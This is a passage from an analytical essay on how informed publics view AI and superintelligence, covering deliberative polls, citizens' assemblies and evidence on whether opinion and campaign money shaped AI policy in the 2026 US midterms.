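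The surveys give a much more consistent picture of current opinion than of how it is changing. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly selected samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. The gap ranged from 57 percent negative and 42 percent positive in the Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post to 52 percent negative and 9 percent positive in Pew's, which also offered a middle answer. Most differences in wording do not erase gaps that wide, but a different middle option, a slightly different sample or another month's data can erase a change of 3 points.

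## What people conclude after informed deliberation

The surveys that Roser compared asked Americans about AI without first giving them time to study it. To find out what people think after studying a subject, organisers bring a random sample together, brief its members and let them question experts and talk to one another. The two main formats are the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that over 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar forums have been held worldwide, on all subjects. Their paper comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such forums, but they acknowledge that the forums are slow, expensive and hard to scale up.

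### How the two formats work

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. It usually has five steps:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the population.
2. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside reviewers have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and agree on questions for experts.
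4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

The result is the change in each participant's answers. The groups are not asked to reach agreement, so someone who fails to persuade her group can still record her dissent.

A citizens' assembly ends with recommendations that its members write and vote on. Organisers invite people at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the assembly matches the population on traits such as age and sex. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies on the use of personal data, randomly selected panels have about 30 to 200 members, and a large assembly may have about 100 members meeting for about 20 days. Members can propose things that no pollster thought to ask about. But a few confident people may do most of the drafting,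 and the final vote doesn't show what members would have thought without the assembly.

A control group answers both surveys of a deliberative poll but doesn't take part in the event. Researchers can then subtract whatever would have happened anyway:

$$\text{effect} = (D_2 - D_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

Here *D* is the share of deliberators who hold a view, *C* is the share of the control group who hold it, and 1 and 2 refer to the first and second surveys. Suppose support for a moratorium on superintelligence rises from 40 to 55 percent among deliberators and from 41 to 47 percent in the control group. The estimated effect is 15 minus 6, or 9 points. The other 6 points might come from the news, or from answering the same questions twice.

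Comparing deliberators with a control group is most reliable if researchers randomly assign people to the two groups after they have agreed to attend. Otherwise the deliberators may be unusually willing to change their minds. Even with a good control group, researchers can't tell whether the briefing, the experts or the discussion changed people's views.

### Deliberative polls on AI

In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes an event it held in October 2025. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law does not cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

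The lab's summary doesn't include the changes in opinion, but the sample sizes show roughly how large a change would have to be to distinguish it from chance. If researchers compared only the final answers of the 202 deliberators and the 273 controls, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±9 points. For Colorado it would be about ±18. Using each person's earlier answers would narrow both margins somewhat, but a 10-point shift in Colorado could still easily be due to chance.

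An earlier deliberative poll asked whether public authorities should use AI to decide where to place refugees, how to run a welfare-to-work programme, and whether to grant parole. According to its abstract, on the website of the lab's parent centre, Stanford's CDDRL, participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. Other studies had found that people who know more about AI like it more, but that could be because people who like AI read more about it. This poll had a control group and surveyed people before and after, so it is better evidence that learning changed their minds. However, participants learned about only three specific uses. People who study superintelligence would also learn that experts disagree about whether anyone could control it, and might well become less supportive.

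The lab also worked with Meta on a 2023 forum about chatbots, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and a control group in each country. Participants met by video in groups of about ten and considered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. According to Stanford's CDDRL, participants became more positive about AI's impact, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of users and non-users moved closer together. This is compatible with Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which balanced information moved people's views further apart, because Kahan compared people with opposed values rather than users with non-users.

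In November 2025 the lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft to run an "Industry-Wide Forum" on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier tasks if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finishing. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than assume them. The institute gives no figures for these conclusions, so the participants who were open to riskier tasks could be a narrow majority or nearly everyone.

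The answer about approval fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that support for a temporary ban drops sharply once compulsory safety measures are an option. But nobody yet knows how to check a comparable safeguard on a superintelligence the way a user can check whether an agent asks for approval before it pays a bill.

### The citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a much fuller account of one process. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 (2.5 percent of those contacted) were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from these volunteers in a lottery weighted to correct imbalances.

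| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Clearly on the political right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The lottery turned the surplus of graduates into a shortage and partly restored the share of people on the political right. It did not balance participants by their opinions of AI, although the survey had asked about them. If worried people were more or less likely than others to volunteer, the lottery would not have corrected for that.

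On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI and met two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second, they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. They reduced these to five on the third day, and on the fourth they wrote proposals, debated them and settled disagreements by vote. The 20 proposals include:

- a federal office for AI, and lasting public funds for AI research;
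- public education about AI, and more money for sport, culture and other activities that bring people together in person;
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and support for people who have to change careers;
- a label for work made by humans, and stronger copyright;
- an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime.

None of the proposals concerns superintelligence or a pause in development. The closest statement is in the preamble, where members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and want limits on its power to make decisions on its own.

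The assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to losing control of AI, even though the public gave control higher priority. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 percent were concerned about job losses. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 percent of all choices, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1 percent. Members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about the most powerful systems, which foreign companies build. The experts may also have said little about losing control. The report's outline of the opening talk covers the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

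The 39 members who completed a questionnaire at the end viewed AI more favourably, on average, than before. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from what they had learned and how much from spending four friendly days as guests of an AI research centre.

### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in AI, runs online consultations called Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions, write their own views and vote on what others have written. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, or 16 per country on average. The organisers recruited them through Prolific, the website Jones uses for his daily survey, and 67 percent were under 35. The project warns that the results are not nationally representative.

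About half of the participants (49.7 percent) wanted an AI that helps them understand community decisions while they decide for themselves, and 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them. Most (70.6 percent) said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than people. People in the earlier deliberative poll became more supportive of AI in decisions such as parole, but using AI as part of a decision is different from letting it set a sentence, and the two groups had very different members. The Dialogues are useful for finding arguments that appeal to people in many countries, but they can't show what share of Indians or Brazilians would accept those arguments.

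### No random sample has yet considered superintelligence

No published deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have asked a random sample about superintelligence or a moratorium on it. Some events came close. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) came from a group that studied AI risk together for five weeks, but the group does not seem to have been a random sample, and its first recommendation is about data centres. In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker wants a means of prevention in place before AI "becomes AGI or superintelligence". The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

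Proposals for citizen deliberation on AI are easier to find. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for using randomly selected citizens to govern AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, but with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next round of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

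The existing results are a poor basis for predicting what a random sample would conclude. Participants in three of the processes became more favourable to AI, but they had discussed public services, chatbots and Swiss policy. None of the published findings shows participants weighing the medical advances that superintelligence might bring against a risk of extinction. The findings also don't show whether participants would trust China or the United States to keep an agreement, one of the main disputes in the House of Lords. After studying the subject, people could decide that a moratorium is necessary, or that it is desirable but impossible to enforce.

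### What an assembly should decide

Supporters of assemblies disagree about how much they should decide. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They are also too slow to choose a response during an emergency, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do.

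In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) divides the work in a similar way but gives citizens more power. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public would submit "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and the council would choose three. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the submissions and test the resulting models.

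Others want a wider remit. The personal essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues for randomly selected bodies that oversee AGI, partly because panels can reconvene quickly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that an assembly independent of companies and governments could slow the AI race. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place, but any hunter can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth four hares to a hunter, staying is the better choice only if he thinks the chance that all the others will stay is greater than one in four.

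On this view, countries and companies race because they don't trust their rivals to slow down, and credible assurance could change that. Landemore and Tang object that AI companies have promised to admit independent evaluators but would define the risk thresholds those evaluators use. Their argument that assurance could slow the race fails if some competitor would rather win than slow down with the others, because that competitor would keep racing even if it trusted its rivals completely.

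The dispute over thresholds is partly a confusion, because a threshold has both a moral and a technical component. Suppose an assembly decides that developers may not run a system with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of escaping control. That is a judgement about acceptable risk. Whether a particular system meets the limit is a technical question, and five evaluators might answer it very differently:

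| Evaluator | Estimated chance of escape per year |
|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 1 in 500,000 |
| C | 1 in 200,000 |
| D | 1 in 10,000 |
| E | 1 in 100 |

The median estimate is 1 in 200,000, so the system passes. The average is about 1 in 500, because evaluator E's estimate outweighs all the others, so the system fails. It also fails if every evaluator has to be satisfied. Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the burden of proof when experts disagree, and engineering knowledge can't settle that. An assembly could reasonably choose the rule and leave the five estimates to the evaluators. It would have to choose before anyone knew which systems would pass, or members might pick the rule that gave the answer they wanted.

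### Whether the briefing decides the result

Critics worry that whoever writes the briefing and chooses the experts can steer the conclusions, and the Swiss assembly gives some grounds for this. The EPFL AI Center organised it, and one of the centre's professors gave the opening talk. The members then recommended lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient, along with Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily notice what a briefing has left out. The members may also have favoured the universities from the start, since 57 percent of the survey's respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, more than trusted any other institution listed.

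For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions. These measures guard against slanted answers better than against a narrow agenda. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes the forum's subject as how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, and the companies involved had little reason to ask whether they should build more capable ones at all. The Swiss members chose their own issues, which protected them from a sponsor's agenda but meant that a subject such as superintelligence could be left out.

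Software may influence a discussion too. Stanford's online platform uses AI to help moderate the small groups, while the Swiss members deliberated without AI. Chwalisz and colleagues warn against AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits regardless of context. People who distrust AI may also be less willing to join a discussion that AI moderates.

Researchers could measure how much the choice of briefing affects participants' conclusions by writing two versions, one acceptable to advocates of a moratorium and one acceptable to AI companies, and giving each to a random half of the small groups. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the objection that the briefing steered participants would be much weaker. An ordinary control group can't provide this check because its members read no briefing.

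### Whether a small group has a mandate

Voters did not elect the 40 people in Lausanne and cannot vote them out. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a broader version of this complaint in a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, which argues that citizens should take over from elected politicians. The reviewer thinks her proposals would remove democracy itself along with the politicians. This objection is serious for an assembly that makes law but weaker for one that advises a parliament, because voters can still punish the parliament for taking bad advice.

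Small size is a separate problem. Even a perfectly random group of 40 has a margin of error of about ±15 points and a 13 percent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population. With 100 members, that chance falls below 1 percent. Enlarging the group still leaves out people in other countries, who face the risk without being consulted.

A global process would include more of those people but would be harder to make representative. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests starting with AI systems that consult hundreds of millions of users within months. Live online deliberation would follow, then national assemblies and finally a global one, and each stage could revise the earlier results. She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy because AI users may not represent humanity, and that the models'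 values could distort their summaries. She also thinks assemblies need official standing, public money and a promise from governments to act on the results. Their mandate would then come more from the institutions that commissioned them than from the lottery that selected their members.

### Whether participants can judge contested forecasts

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. Forty people won't learn which estimate is right from four days of discussion, and they may just believe the most likeable expert. Legislators face the same difficulty, though, and usually spend less time on the subject.

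People can discuss a technology that doesn't exist yet. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a citizens' jury, which is like a citizens' assembly but smaller. A representative sample of Brussels residents considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. The organisers used fiction and AI-generated pictures to make the system easier to imagine. Everyone knows what losing electricity is like, so the jurors could judge who should lose it first. They would have much less experience to draw on in judging whether a machine cleverer than any person would obey instructions.

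Organisers of an assembly on superintelligence could avoid choosing a forecast by asking members what they would want if superintelligence were 5 years away, 20 years away or impossible, and if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1, 5 or 20 percent. Members might support a moratorium only above a certain risk, or support early warning systems in every case. Governments would still have to decide which forecast to believe, but they would know what an informed group of citizens wanted under each one. If members gave the same answer in every case, the disagreement among experts would matter much less.

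## Whether public opinion changes what governments do

A citizens' assembly could tell a government what informed people want, but the government could still ignore it, as governments often ignore majorities in ordinary polls. Whether a majority gets its way depends on more than its size. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States favour more regulation of AI, for example, but the federal government has resisted it.

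### Why a large majority can lose

Opinions vary in direction (which side a person takes), intensity (how strongly she holds the view) and salience (how much the issue matters to her compared with other issues). Most polls report only direction, but intensity and salience matter in elections because an issue helps or hurts a politician only when it changes how people vote, donate or campaign.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters. Of these, 70,000 mildly favour a rule that makes AI companies test their systems before release, 5,000 would change their vote to stop it, and 25,000 have no view. One candidate supports the rule, the other opposes it, and they are otherwise tied. The voters who favour the rule and those with no view vote on prices or healthcare, and both groups split evenly. All 5,000 opponents vote for the candidate who opposes the rule, who wins by 52,500 to 47,500.

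The candidate who supports the rule breaks even if

$$F \times f = O$$

where *F* is the share of voters who favour the rule, *f* is the fraction of them who would change their vote for it and *O* is the share who would change their vote to stop it. Here *f* is 0.05/0.70, or about 7 percent. The rule becomes safe to support once one in 14 of the people who favour it cares enough to vote on it.

A strong opinion doesn't always change votes. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, Gallup, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and 48 percent of all Americans strongly opposed one. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most Republicans who voted in November opposed a new data centre near them and still mostly chose Republican candidates. Some may have faced no conflict, since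 several Republican candidates had turned against data centres too.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Only 6% of 3,008 registered American voters named AI as one of their two most important issues in a survey that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

AI looked more important in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 voters, ending on election day, 3 November, and asked how much various factors mattered to their vote for Congress. The first three figures below come from Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), and the last from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

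| Factor | Share who called it "crucial" |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | Just over half |
| High prices | About half |
| AI | About a quarter |
| Data centres | 23% |

AI's importance may not have quadrupled between June and November, because the two polls asked about it differently. The AP poll let voters call any number of factors crucial, while The Argument's respondents could choose only two. When the AP poll asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

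Polls from the weeks before the election also put the economy first. Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called it very important to their vote. In a Gallup survey of 1–19 October, half of respondents called the economy extremely important and half said the same of healthcare (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

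Fear of superintelligence does not seem to explain even the modest rank that AI has among voters' political issues. In The Argument's survey, 27 percent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, and 25 percent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2 percent or so, who put AI in their top two, make up about 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 percent ranked AI that highly. The difference could easily be due to chance or rounding.

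Data centres are a better candidate, because people can see them and worry about their effect on electricity bills. Almost equal shares of voters called AI and data centres crucial, though the published figures don't show whether they were the same people. Jobs may matter as well. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose 7 points in a year, to 27 percent. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for all of these fears. That is plausible, but to confirm it a pollster would have to ask the voters who called AI crucial what they had in mind.

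Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans didn't become clear until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Superintelligence might likewise become a leading issue only after something goes badly wrong.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Public First, which is not the polling firm of the same name, supports stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals:

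| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate of 91 percent mostly reflects races its candidates were already favoured to win.

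This probably also explains why Stan (2026) could report in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* says that Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races but gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites The Intercept's analysis of official records, which found $50.7 million of spending on primaries, with only 5 percent of direct spending going to contested general-election races. The original report, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), presents the change of tactics as a response to public backlash. Leading the Future gave a different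 reason, saying that money does more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. A determined minority also has more influence in primaries. If 20,000 people vote in the invented district's primary, including 2,500 determined opponents of the rule, those opponents are an eighth of the electorate.

In June, Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as buried by the industry's money, but Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit, so the result doesn't show that the side with more money wins. The race also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million from Brockman, who withdrew it after OpenAI employees objected strongly.

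Election results can't show whether the money frightened legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks it was meant to stop them from taking up AI safety at all. If a legislator drops a bill because she remembers what happened to Bores, the money has worked. Researchers could look for this by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after June, especially in districts with competitive primaries.

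Some candidates who received the industry's help distanced themselves from its views. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### Races in which AI featured

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says opposition to data centres helped shape important races. The table shows some of the races commentators cite.

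| Race | How AI featured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa (D) promised a moratorium on building data centres | She beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott |
| Ohio Senate | Critics attacked Jon Husted (R) over tax breaks for data centres | He lost to Sherrod Brown |
| South Carolina Senate | Pro-industry groups spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Darline Graham (R), depending on the count | She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points |
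| Colorado's 8th House district | Manny Rutinel (D) campaigned on his work on state AI law | He won |
| Florida's 25th House district | Leading the Future had backed Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primary | He won |

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, as Hinojosa did in Texas.

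The South Carolina result could mean that AI money repels voters, but a simpler explanation is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. About nine in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor in their vote, and about two-thirds said Trump's policies had fuelled inflation. Democrats benefited from that anger whether or not they attacked data centres.

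### Evidence and campaigners' claims

AP, CBS and NBC were partners in the same exit poll, so their reports that AI mattered count as one piece of evidence. In NBC's version, 56 percent of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor, and 76 percent opposed having one in their community.

CBS News says opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, since most opponents voted for them. But most opponents would probably have voted for Democrats even if data centres had changed no votes. For example, if Democrats won 54 percent of the vote and opinions on data centres were unrelated to party, they would also win 54 percent of opponents. It would be more useful to compare the votes of opponents and supporters who were otherwise alike, including in their party and their view of the economy.

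NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll, cited by the campaign group Climate Power, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The poll result doesn't show that the issue won Democrats votes, and Climate Power wants politicians to think it wins elections. AP-NORC's September poll had found that many adults trusted neither party on AI.

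The head of the League of Conservation Voters said that Husted lost his seat because of data-centre tax breaks. He too has an interest in that conclusion, but Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had earlier called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". A party has little reason to invent a weakness in its own candidate, so the committee's remark is better evidence that the issue hurt him, though it doesn't show that he would otherwise have won.

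Local votes provide the clearest evidence, because voters answered a question only about data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, according to NDTV Profit. These cities may not be typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already organised. A resident who opposes a data centre may also have no view on superintelligence.

Researchers could estimate how many votes the issue of AI moved by comparing Democrats who campaigned on it with similar Democrats who didn't, and checking whose vote share rose more since the previous election. They would have to account for candidates choosing to campaign on AI where they expected it to help. But politicians may act before anyone does such a study. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI. If enough of his colleagues believe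 that, the election could change policy even if AI decided none of the races.

### Policy in Washington, the states and Britain

Trump has refused to put stricter federal oversight of AI into law, and the safety principles that six developers accepted in September are voluntary. Most Americans would welcome a slowdown, but most also want to develop AI faster than China. Federal policy matches the second preference but not the first.

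Congress's rules would make it hard for a majority to pass AI laws even if its members shared the public's view. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The President can also veto a bill that gets them. These obstacles help whoever opposes a bill, which isn't always the industry. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a central dispute is whether a single federal law should override state laws on AI. A Senate minority could block a weak federal law written to replace strict state laws, just as it could block strict federal rules.

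State legislatures have been more active on AI than Congress. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 both passed in 2026. These bills don't clearly show that public opinion was the reason, because Democrats control both legislatures and had their own reasons to oppose Trump's approach. Since Republican voters mostly want more regulation too, a better test is whether Republican states also pass such laws. Donalds's position suggests that some might.

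The content of a law matters as much as its passage. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given the developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits. Certification could appeal to voters who want oversight, but counting such a bill as a victory for public opinion would overlook the legal defence, which could appeal to companies.

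In a 2012 study, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion and policy on 39 issues across the American states. Policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, and it followed opinion more closely on salient issues. A mismatch between opinion and policy on AI would therefore be ordinary.

Britain has no frontier AI bill, even though the governing party promised binding regulation in 2024 and the British public is among the most cautious about AI. The government could pass one without the obstacles a bill faces in Congress, because it has a large majority in the House of Commons and the House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them. But the Lords debates showed that ministers preferred to rely on existing regulators. They may have judged that few people would change their vote over the lack of a bill, or they may believe that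 regulation would reduce investment in Britain.

A shortage of workable proposals could also delay action. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Sun, a journalist who covers the industry, said that many American politicians want to act on AI but don't yet know how. She described protests against data centres as the only way people feel they can influence AI. If people have no obvious way to influence safety standards, they will mostly direct their efforts at stopping data centres.

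### Three explanations and how to test them

One account holds that officials follow public opinion once an issue becomes salient. In a 1983 study of American opinion over several decades, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that when opinion and policy both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Abbott's reversal on data centres fits this account. He had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but after opposition grew he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, which suggests that salient opinion can change an official's stated position before it changes government practice.

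Another account holds that organised interests win when most voters aren't paying attention. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy after controlling for those of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so it is hard to tell whose preferences mattered. AI adds a further complication because well-funded organisations lobby on both sides. A strict rule could pass because Public First lobbied for it, yet look like a response to public opinion.

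Leaders may also create the opinion they later cite. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's position. If Republicans become less worried about the speed of AI because Trump opposes slowing it, he can then say that his voters agree with him. A poll taken then would show policy matching Republican opinion, and would wrongly suggest that the opinion came first.

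The first two accounts are compatible, since public opinion could shape policy on data centres while companies get their way on technical rules for advanced models. To test this, researchers could follow bills on both subjects through the same legislatures. If companies usually lost on data centres but won on model testing, despite similar majorities against them in the polls, the likely reason would be that data centres matter more to voters. The researchers would need to compare bills that would cost industry similar amounts, because companies fight harder when more is at stake.

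To tell whether a politician is leading or following public opinion, researchers need to survey the same people before and after the politician changes position. Abbott's reversal would have been a good opportunity. If Republicans in Texas had turned against data centres before his announcement, he was probably following them. If their views changed only afterwards, and Republicans in neighbouring states didn't change theirs, he was probably leading. The same test would work if Trump ever publicly backed slowing the development of superintelligence, provided somebody had already surveyed his supporters.
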